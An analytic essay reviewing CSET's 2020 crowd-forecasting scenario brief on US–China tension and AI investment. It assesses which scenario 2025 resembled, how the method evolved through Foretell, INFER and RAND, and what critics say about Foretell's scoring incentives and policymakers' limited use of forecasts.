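The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *What percentage of O visas will go to Chinese nationals* (2020) shows that the crowd correctly expected the Chinese share to fall but underestimated the drop. US–China tension probably doesn't account for the whole drop. CSET used the Chinese share of visas to remove the effect of the pandemic, but Fortune (2021) reported that student visas for people from mainland China fell by 99 percent in the six months to September 2020, compared with 88 percent for applicants from India. It attributed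 most of the Chinese decline to pandemic travel restrictions. If O visas followed a similar course, the Chinese share would have dropped even if relations had not worsened.

### Which scenario 2025 resembled

Tense Economic-Security Balance, the scenario that combines US–China rivalry with an AI boom, fits 2025 best.

| Predictor | What happened by 2025 | Domestic & Securitized | Virtually Integrated | Tense Economic-Security Balance |
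|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China tensions | Up, with some easing late in the year | Fits | Does not fit | Fits |
| Defense Department investment in AI | Up | Fits | Does not fit | Fits |
| Commercial investment in AI | Up | Does not fit | Fits | Fits |
| Skilled-labour migration | Recovered after 2020, then met new restrictions | Partly fits | Partly fits | Not a predictor |
| Remote work in technology | Up | Does not fit | Fits | Not a predictor |

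The United States exported $106.3 billion of goods to China in 2025 and imported $308.4 billion, according to Commerce Department data in Opportimes' *Increase in the US trade deficit* (2026). The total of about $415 billion was 26 percent lower than in 2020. If trade had kept growing at the rate the brief projected, about $25 billion a year, it would have reached nearly $750 billion. Imports from China fell by 30 percent in 2025 alone, as Black Belt News Network's *The US trade deficit in goods widened in 2025* reported, in a year when President Trump put new tariffs on almost every trading partner. The United States had also restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022.

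Lin, Hart and colleagues (2026), in *Surveying the Experts*, describe repeated spikes in tension over trade and Taiwan, but then some stabilisation after Trump and Xi Jinping reached a series of agreements late in the year. Kelly and Hirson, in *Can the United States and China Find a New Equilibrium*, call the result of the two leaders' October summit in Busan "a tenuous new equilibrium".

American opinion of China worsened, contrary to the crowd's forecast. According to CSET, forecasters expected unfavourable views to fall to 68 percent by 2022 if Joe Biden won the 2020 election. In March 2023, Pew found that 83 percent of Americans viewed China unfavourably (National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, 2023).

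The Japanese metric moved the other way. Japan sent up fighters against Chinese aircraft 722 times in fiscal year 2021 and 366 times in fiscal year 2025, according to the Japanese Ministry of Defense's *Annual Report on JASDF fighters scramble (FY2025)* (2026). Yet in December 2025, Chinese carrier-based fighters repeatedly directed their radar at Japanese fighters. In an index that gave this metric a quarter of the weight, as the brief's simple average did, the drop would have pointed to lower tension, though few people in Tokyo would have agreed that tension had eased.

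For defence investment, the best recent figures come from *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026), which counts federal contracts that mention AI in their descriptions. Agencies had committed $7.2 billion in the contracts from September 2023 to March 2026, up from $675 million in the preceding batch, which began in January 2022. The later period is longer, but spending per month still rose several times over. The Defense Department accounted for 98.9 percent of the contracts' potential value, the larger sum the government might eventually pay. Some of the growth may come from officials writing "AI" into more descriptions, but that is unlikely to explain a tenfold increase.

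Private money did not dry up, contrary to the Domestic & Securitized scenario. Denford and colleagues cite a projection that worldwide spending on AI would grow from $1.75 trillion in 2025 to $2.52 trillion in 2026. The investment boom followed the success of language models such as ChatGPT, released in November 2022. The cause in the scenarios was different, since Aiken and Page had expected the pandemic to create demand for automation.

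Migration is harder to judge. The H-1B figures for 2021 show a strong recovery at the largest companies, but in September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B petitions. A fall in skilled migration would fit the Domestic & Securitized scenario, while a dispute over it between government and industry would fit Tense Economic-Security Balance.

Hansen, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *Remote Work across Jobs, Companies, and Space*, studied more than 500 million job postings in five English-speaking countries and found "an enduring shift" to remote work. The remote share of software engineering job postings rose from 2.6 percent in early 2020 to at least 9.5 percent by the third quarter of 2021, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *What percentage of software engineer job postings* (2021).

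Domestic & Securitized also predicted an almost complete separation of the two economies and a retreat from global supply chains. With $415 billion in trade, the two economies are far from separate. The United States bought less from China, but it had record imports from 46 countries in 2025, led by Mexico, Taiwan and Vietnam, according to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis (2026). Rising prices make records in current dollars easy to set, so these records don't prove that trade became more global, but they are evidence against a general retreat.

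The winning scenario had an advantage in this comparison because it has only three of the five predictors, which gave it fewer chances to be wrong. Some of its other details look wrong. For example, the conflict between privacy and security has not reshaped American party politics.

### The Pentagon and the AI companies

Growing tension between the defence establishment and the technology industry was meant to set Tense Economic-Security Balance apart from Domestic & Securitized.

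In early 2026 a serious dispute did break out. Anthropic, a leading AI developer, refused to let the government use its tools for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The defense secretary then labelled the company a supply chain risk. According to Denford and colleagues, this effectively ended its work with the whole federal government.

This dispute matches the scenario only loosely. The firms in the scenario resist limits on hiring and sales, whereas Anthropic was setting limits on what a customer could do with its product. The dispute also came after 2025, and it involved one company while others were selling more to the Pentagon than ever. Denford and colleagues found that large established firms had come to dominate federal AI contracting, which small firms had dominated in 2022.

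The metrics that Aiken and Page had in mind would have captured this poorly. A count of antitrust actions would have missed the Anthropic dispute. If analysts had taken an increase in defence contracts as a sign of less tension, that metric would have pointed away from the scenario that best fits what happened.

### What the forecasts could have shown in 2020

Page and colleagues named Tense Economic-Security Balance as one of the two most likely scenarios. This is modest evidence for the method, because a random pick of two of the three scenarios would include the right one two-thirds of the time. It was also possible to expect more tension with China without a crowd forecast, since the trade war was in its third year.

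Telling the two leading scenarios apart was harder. The brief relied on commercial investment to do this, but CSET's later categories would class that metric's score of 0.2 as no departure.

Better forecasting would not have helped in CSET's test, because even perfect forecasts would have tipped the balance slightly toward Domestic & Securitized. The actual departures for technology revenue, private fundraising and machine learning jobs were −0.1, −0.3 and −0.2, which average −0.2 for commercial investment. Fundraising did fall short at the time. The crowd had thought $60–80 billion most likely for the second half of 2020, but the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How much funding will private U.S. tech companies raise* (2020) put the total at $40–60 billion.

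The signals changed within months. Machine learning postings jumped in early 2021, and the five large companies took in more than $590 billion in the first half of that year. The crowd had given that total only an 18 percent chance in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *What will the combined revenue of Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Facebook, and Microsoft* (2020). These results favoured an AI boom. Trade with China returned to about its old trend line in 2021, so an analyst who relied on that measure would have concluded that tensions were easing. Four years later, trade fell to $415 billion.

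The brief gave remote work a high score, which drew attention to a lasting change, but remote work was not a predictor of the scenario that best fits events. Forecasting on every question behind the brief closed long before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

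## What became of the method, and what critics say

CSET changed the method twice in the 14 months after the brief. It wrote scenarios that it could tell apart using trade statistics, and it asked outside experts which developments mattered.

### Scenarios for semiconductors

In December 2020, CSET opened a cluster of questions about semiconductor decoupling, the separation of the American and Chinese chip industries. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's archive preserves the four scenarios behind them. In one, China can still buy foreign chips but has trouble buying the machines that make them. Subsidies can't replace engineers with years of practical experience, so China stays dependent on imports, and the United States and its allies can still threaten to cut off its chips later. American and allied equipment makers lose some revenue but recover as chipmakers build more factories outside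 China. In another, the allies restrict chips but put few limits on equipment, and China learns to make its own chips.

The questions covered American exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and Chinese imports of both. Another, archived as the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *What percentage of the combined revenue of the top five semiconductor manufacturing* (2020), was about the share of their revenue that the leading equipment makers would earn in China.

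These metrics fit their scenarios much better than those in the October brief because CSET asked a narrower question, about one industry and one kind of policy. If equipment sales fell below trend while chip sales held up, that would be evidence for the first scenario, and the reverse would be evidence for the second.

### The Pentagon and Silicon Valley

A year later, *Wisdom of the Crowd as Arbiter of Expert Disagreement* (Page, 2021) examined the relationship between the Defense Department and Silicon Valley, which Page defined as American technology companies that don't depend on defence contracts. He consulted 17 stakeholders from government, industry and academia. In interviews, he asked what a better or worse relationship would look like. He then asked participants to imagine that it had turned out better or worse than they expected, and to give the most likely reasons.

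From the answers, Page took two measures of the relationship itself: contracts between the two sides, and the department's access to technical talent. He also took six factors that affect it:

- Chinese military aggression
- Chinese technological capabilities
- the strength of the American technology sector
- political polarisation in the United States
- distrust of the military and government
- protests in Silicon Valley

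CSET then chose 19 metrics to represent these. The experts therefore decided what mattered, but not how to measure it.

In a survey, the stakeholders forecast the same metrics as the crowd. For a metric with a numerical history, they picked one of five bands around the projected trend. "On trend", for example, meant between the 35th and 65th percentiles of the projection. Percentiles are easy to interpret, unlike the brief's trend departures. Because Page compared the crowd with experts rather than with a trend line, he could also use yes-or-no questions. One of the 19 metrics was whether Chinese forces would fire on a foreign vessel in the South China Sea, which the October calculation could not have included.

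Ten stakeholders expected the relationship to improve over five years, and the other seven expected it to stay the same or worsen. Page looked for metrics on which the two groups gave different forecasts, and compared both groups' forecasts with those of the crowd, whose 382 members had made more than 2,700 forecasts by 4 November 2021. The two groups differed significantly on three metrics.

| Metric | "Improve" group | "Same or worse" group | Crowd |
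|---|---|---|---|
| Americans with low confidence in the military, 2024 | 28% | 31% | 31% |
| Yearly revenue of five large technology companies, mid-2024 | $2.6 trillion | $2.3 trillion | $2.3 trillion |
| Yearly value of those companies' Defense Department contracts, mid-2024 | $1.9 billion | $1.4 billion | $1.4 billion |

The crowd sided with the less hopeful group each time. CSET wanted this sort of result, in which a third party with a good record helps settle a dispute.

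However, it settles less than it seems to. Contracts are one of the two measures of the relationship, so people who disagree about contracts are largely restating their disagreement about the relationship, not explaining it. Revenue represents the strength of the technology sector, and the stakeholders were split on whether a stronger sector would help the relationship (24 percent) or harm it (29 percent), so the crowd's revenue forecast has no agreed implication. That leaves confidence in the military, where the groups were three percentage points apart.

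With 19 metrics, some differences could also be due to chance. If the groups did not differ and the metrics were independent, tests at the usual 5 percent level would give three or more significant results about 7 percent of the time. Page does not report a correction for this. He found that the optimists' forecasts were more optimistic on most of the factors, as one would expect, which is some reassurance.

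The crowd was more hopeful than the stakeholders on other metrics. It gave a 25 percent chance of an employee protest over defence work at a large technology company within a year, while the stakeholders gave 46 percent. It also expected the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, to turn more prototypes into large purchases. Page did not combine these answers into a forecast for the relationship as a whole.

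The crowd also had newer information, as it had in October 2020. It expected private technology companies to raise $239 billion a year by mid-2024, compared with the stakeholders' $183 billion, but data showing a 25 percent jump had come out after the stakeholders answered. Page used this to show the value of writing expectations down, which let the stakeholders see that the jump was a surprise instead of believing afterwards that they had expected it.

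The study's main advance was in relevance. The brief relied on its authors' judgment of which way each predictor pointed, while the study asked stakeholders, so readers can see how widely people in the field share each assumption. In the survey, 82 percent of stakeholders said that more Chinese aggression would improve the relationship, and 76 percent said that more protests would harm it. But there were only 17 stakeholders, and not all were outsiders, since one was Catherine Aiken, a co-author of *Future Indices*. The appendix names 19 participants, six of whom answered the survey without being interviewed, so part of the group was rating factors that others had proposed.

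The survey also did not produce probabilities. "Strong positive" gives a direction and a rough size, but nobody can use it to calculate how much a Chinese attack should raise the chance of a better relationship. Page acknowledged that the method left out factors it could not measure, including AI regulation and the Defense Department's culture. He recommended pairing it with scenario planning and adding conditional forecasts, which estimate what will happen if a government does or does not adopt a policy.

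### INFER and RAND

Foretell closed as a separate site weeks after this study. Russell (2022) told its forecasters on 31 January 2022, in *Foretell Now Part of INFER Program Supporting U.S. Government Policymaking*, that it had joined INFER (Integrated Forecasting and Estimates of Risk). Russell was chief scientist of the University of Maryland's Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security, which ran INFER with Cultivate Labs, the company that had built Foretell. US government policymakers would now define the questions, which was a simpler way to address the problem of relevance than interviewing experts.

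Open Philanthropy recommended a two-year grant of $7,993,780 for the laboratory to develop two forecasting platforms. According to the RAND Forecasting Initiative (2024), INFER's founders hoped to add classified government sites to the public one.

RAND took over the platform in February 2024 and relaunched it under the RAND name that September. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *RAND’s 2024 Forecasting Impact Overview* (2024) reports 32,565 forecasts on 124 questions that year. Most of the work it describes involved questions for particular research projects, on subjects such as Russian disinformation before the German elections and security in Africa. RAND also hired six of the best forecasters to mentor its analysts. The overview does not mention trend departures or any index of scenarios.

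In May 2025, RAND (2025) still said the RAND Forecasting Initiative aimed to be the world's leading crowd forecasting enterprise on policy questions. The initiative had closed by August 2026. Its closing notice gives no date or reason for the closure. The notice lists 3,433 forecasters, 200,901 forecasts and 409 published questions, of which the archive keeps the 298 that received scores.

### What the scoring rewarded

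Published criticism of *Future Indices* seems scarce. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, describes the method in its guide to forecasting as a way to connect narrow questions with broad ones, and says that such models "have not been tested extensively". Its guide mistakenly defines trend departures as departures from the scenarios rather than from past trends. Most other criticism is about the Foretell platform or crowd forecasting in general.

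The most technical criticism comes from Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*. Sempere had led Foretell's ranking in 2020. He and Lawsen proved that the platform's scoring rule was not proper, meaning that forecasters could sometimes improve their expected score by reporting something other than their real opinion.

The fault lies in how the rule treated time. It averaged a forecaster's score over the period a question was open, and a question closed early if the event happened. Suppose an event has a 10 percent chance of happening in the next two weeks, and otherwise the question runs for a year and resolves as "no". If the event happens, a forecast p made at the start counts for the question's whole life. If it doesn't, that forecast counts for only two weeks out of 52, and the forecaster can enter zero for the rest. Using a Brier score with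 a single square, the expected score is

0.1 × (1 − p)² + 0.9 × (2 ÷ 52) × p²

A lower score is better, and the minimum is at p = 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.035), or about 74 percent, so someone who believes the probability is 10 percent does best by entering 74 percent.

This hardly affects the brief, because its metrics were totals and shares that nobody could know until the period ended. It matters more for the Pentagon study, which introduced yes-or-no questions about events such as a shooting in the South China Sea. If forecasters respond to the incentive, their early probabilities on these questions will be too high. Sempere and Lawsen doubt anyone does this deliberately, but think forecasters may learn to do it from their scores without noticing.

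One Foretell forecaster, in the top one percent, acknowledged a related temptation when forecasting whether the US government would file an antitrust suit against Apple, Amazon or Facebook by January 2025. He wrote that a "yes" would earn him many points, while a "no" would probably come only years later, when he would no longer care. CSET had proposed antitrust actions as a metric for tension between the defence establishment and the technology industry, so forecasts like his could have distorted that predictor.

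Foretell's scoring also gave people an incentive to copy the crowd, which could have affected every metric in the brief. Foretell ranked people by the sum of their relative scores, which compare a forecaster with the others on the same question. This had the advantage that nobody lost by answering a question on which the crowd was already nearly right. To see why it also rewarded copying, suppose two people give an event chances of 20 and 60 percent, and a third enters the midpoint of 40. If the event happens, the first two get Brier scores of 1.28 and 0.32, an average of 0.80, while the copier scores 0.72. If it doesn't happen, their average is 0.40 and the copier scores 0.32. Either way, the copier beats the average by 0.08 without needing to know anything about the subject.

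Sempere and Lawsen argue that copied forecasts make the crowd slow to react, because people who copy on many questions rarely come back to update their forecasts. This delay would be a defect in a warning system.

They also argue that competition discourages people from sharing what they know, since rivals can use it. But the archive records 183,752 written rationales, more than nine for every ten forecasts. Forecasters on Foretell and its successors evidently did explain their forecasts often, although the number doesn't show how much of what they wrote was useful.

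### Forecasts that nobody uses

Better scoring would not help if policymakers ignored the forecasts. *Forecasting in Policymaking*, from fp21, a group that works on reforming American foreign policy institutions, cites a study of the US intelligence community's forecasting tournament and a similar effort. The study found that policymakers had essentially ignored the forecasts. fp21 concedes that forecasting may turn out to be "more of a parlor game", but still wants to test ways of using forecasts.

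Some critics therefore argue, more bluntly, that donors should stop funding forecasting. They say it is an enjoyable hobby that can easily feel more useful than it is, and that after years of funding for forecasting platforms, supporters should be able to name decisions that went better because of it. RAND's 2024 review describes research that used the forecasts, and policies the forecasts might inform, but no decision that changed because of them.

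Supporters can fairly answer that some uses are secret, particularly in intelligence work, and that research institutes, including CSET, can seldom prove which decisions their reports changed. These points explain why evidence is missing but don't supply any, so a donor who cannot see the confidential record has little reason to assume that it is impressive.

Another defence is that forecasts go unused for reasons unrelated to their accuracy. An official who acts on an unwelcome forecast may have to admit a mistake or give up some control over a decision, while one who likes the forecast would probably have acted the same way without it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* likewise warns that a new government programme would have to take account of incentives within and between agencies. It suggested the RAND Forecasting Initiative as one of two organisations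 that could build a pilot, but the initiative has since closed.

If this diagnosis is right, spending more on accuracy is a mistake, and the general idea behind *Future Indices* looks better than its execution. Senior officials tend to think about a handful of plausible futures and the decisions each would require. A 63 percent chance of some narrow event means little to them on its own, but may be useful as a sign that one of those futures is becoming more likely. Page and colleagues saw this in 2020 but had no way to tell how strong a sign a given forecast was.

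### Choosing questions by what they would change

The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped found, has worked on this gap with a method called conditional trees. Forecasters start with the large question and estimate how its probability would change if some nearer event did or did not happen. They keep the events whose outcomes would change that probability most, and can then repeat the process with still earlier events.

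The invented figures used earlier for trade and remote work show what this adds. Suppose that Domestic & Securitized and Virtually Integrated are the only possibilities and begin at 50 percent each. Weak trade had a 60 percent chance on the way to the first and 20 percent on the way to the second, so its overall chance is 40 percent. Seeing it would raise Domestic & Securitized to 75 percent, and not seeing it would lower it to 33. The average shift to expect from the trade question is therefore

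0.4 × 25 + 0.6 × 16.7 = 20 percentage points

The chance of a jump in remote work was 70 or 80 percent, depending on the scenario, and 75 percent overall. A jump would raise the probability of Virtually Integrated from 50 percent to only 53, and no jump would lower it to 40. The average shift is 0.75 × 3.3 + 0.25 × 10, or 5 points. By this measure, the trade question is four times as informative as the remote work question.

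The inputs are still opinions, and nobody can score a judgement about what would have followed from an event that never happened. But because the opinions are written down as numbers, two analysts can tell whether they disagree about the chance of weak trade or about what weak trade would mean.

RAND, working with the forecasting platform Metaculus, has since set out a procedure that resembles the one in CSET's brief but adds the steps it lacked. Analysts agree on a topic with the people who will use the results, write scenarios, and break each one down into driving forces and observable signals. They turn the signals into forecasting questions and keep those with the most information value. They revise the scenarios as forecasts change and questions resolve, and brief policymakers in time for the next round of planning. RAND describes the approach as exploratory.

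In *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, also from RAND, Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026) propose that intelligence analysts use forecasting within their existing methods, including scenario planning and exercises in which a team argues from the adversary's side. This would be a smaller change for an agency than adopting a new platform.

A crowd may not be the right source for the numbers. RAND's *How to Forecast China's Lithography Leap* compares crowd forecasting with the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts give estimates, see one another's and revise their own. Its subject is China's efforts to build its own lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon. One of the two questions the RAND Forecasting Initiative had put to its crowd was whether a Chinese organisation would produce, before 1 January 2026, an advanced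 deep-ultraviolet machine able to process at least 140 wafers an hour.

According to ThinkTankWeekly's *How to Forecast China's Lithography Leap* (2026), a summary of the report, the two groups named similar influences and the experts were slightly more accurate. However, the forecasts were for 2026 and 2030, so only those for 2026 could have been scored when the report came out in May 2026. On a single yes-or-no question, the group that gives the right answer a higher probability scores better, whether or not it had better reasons.
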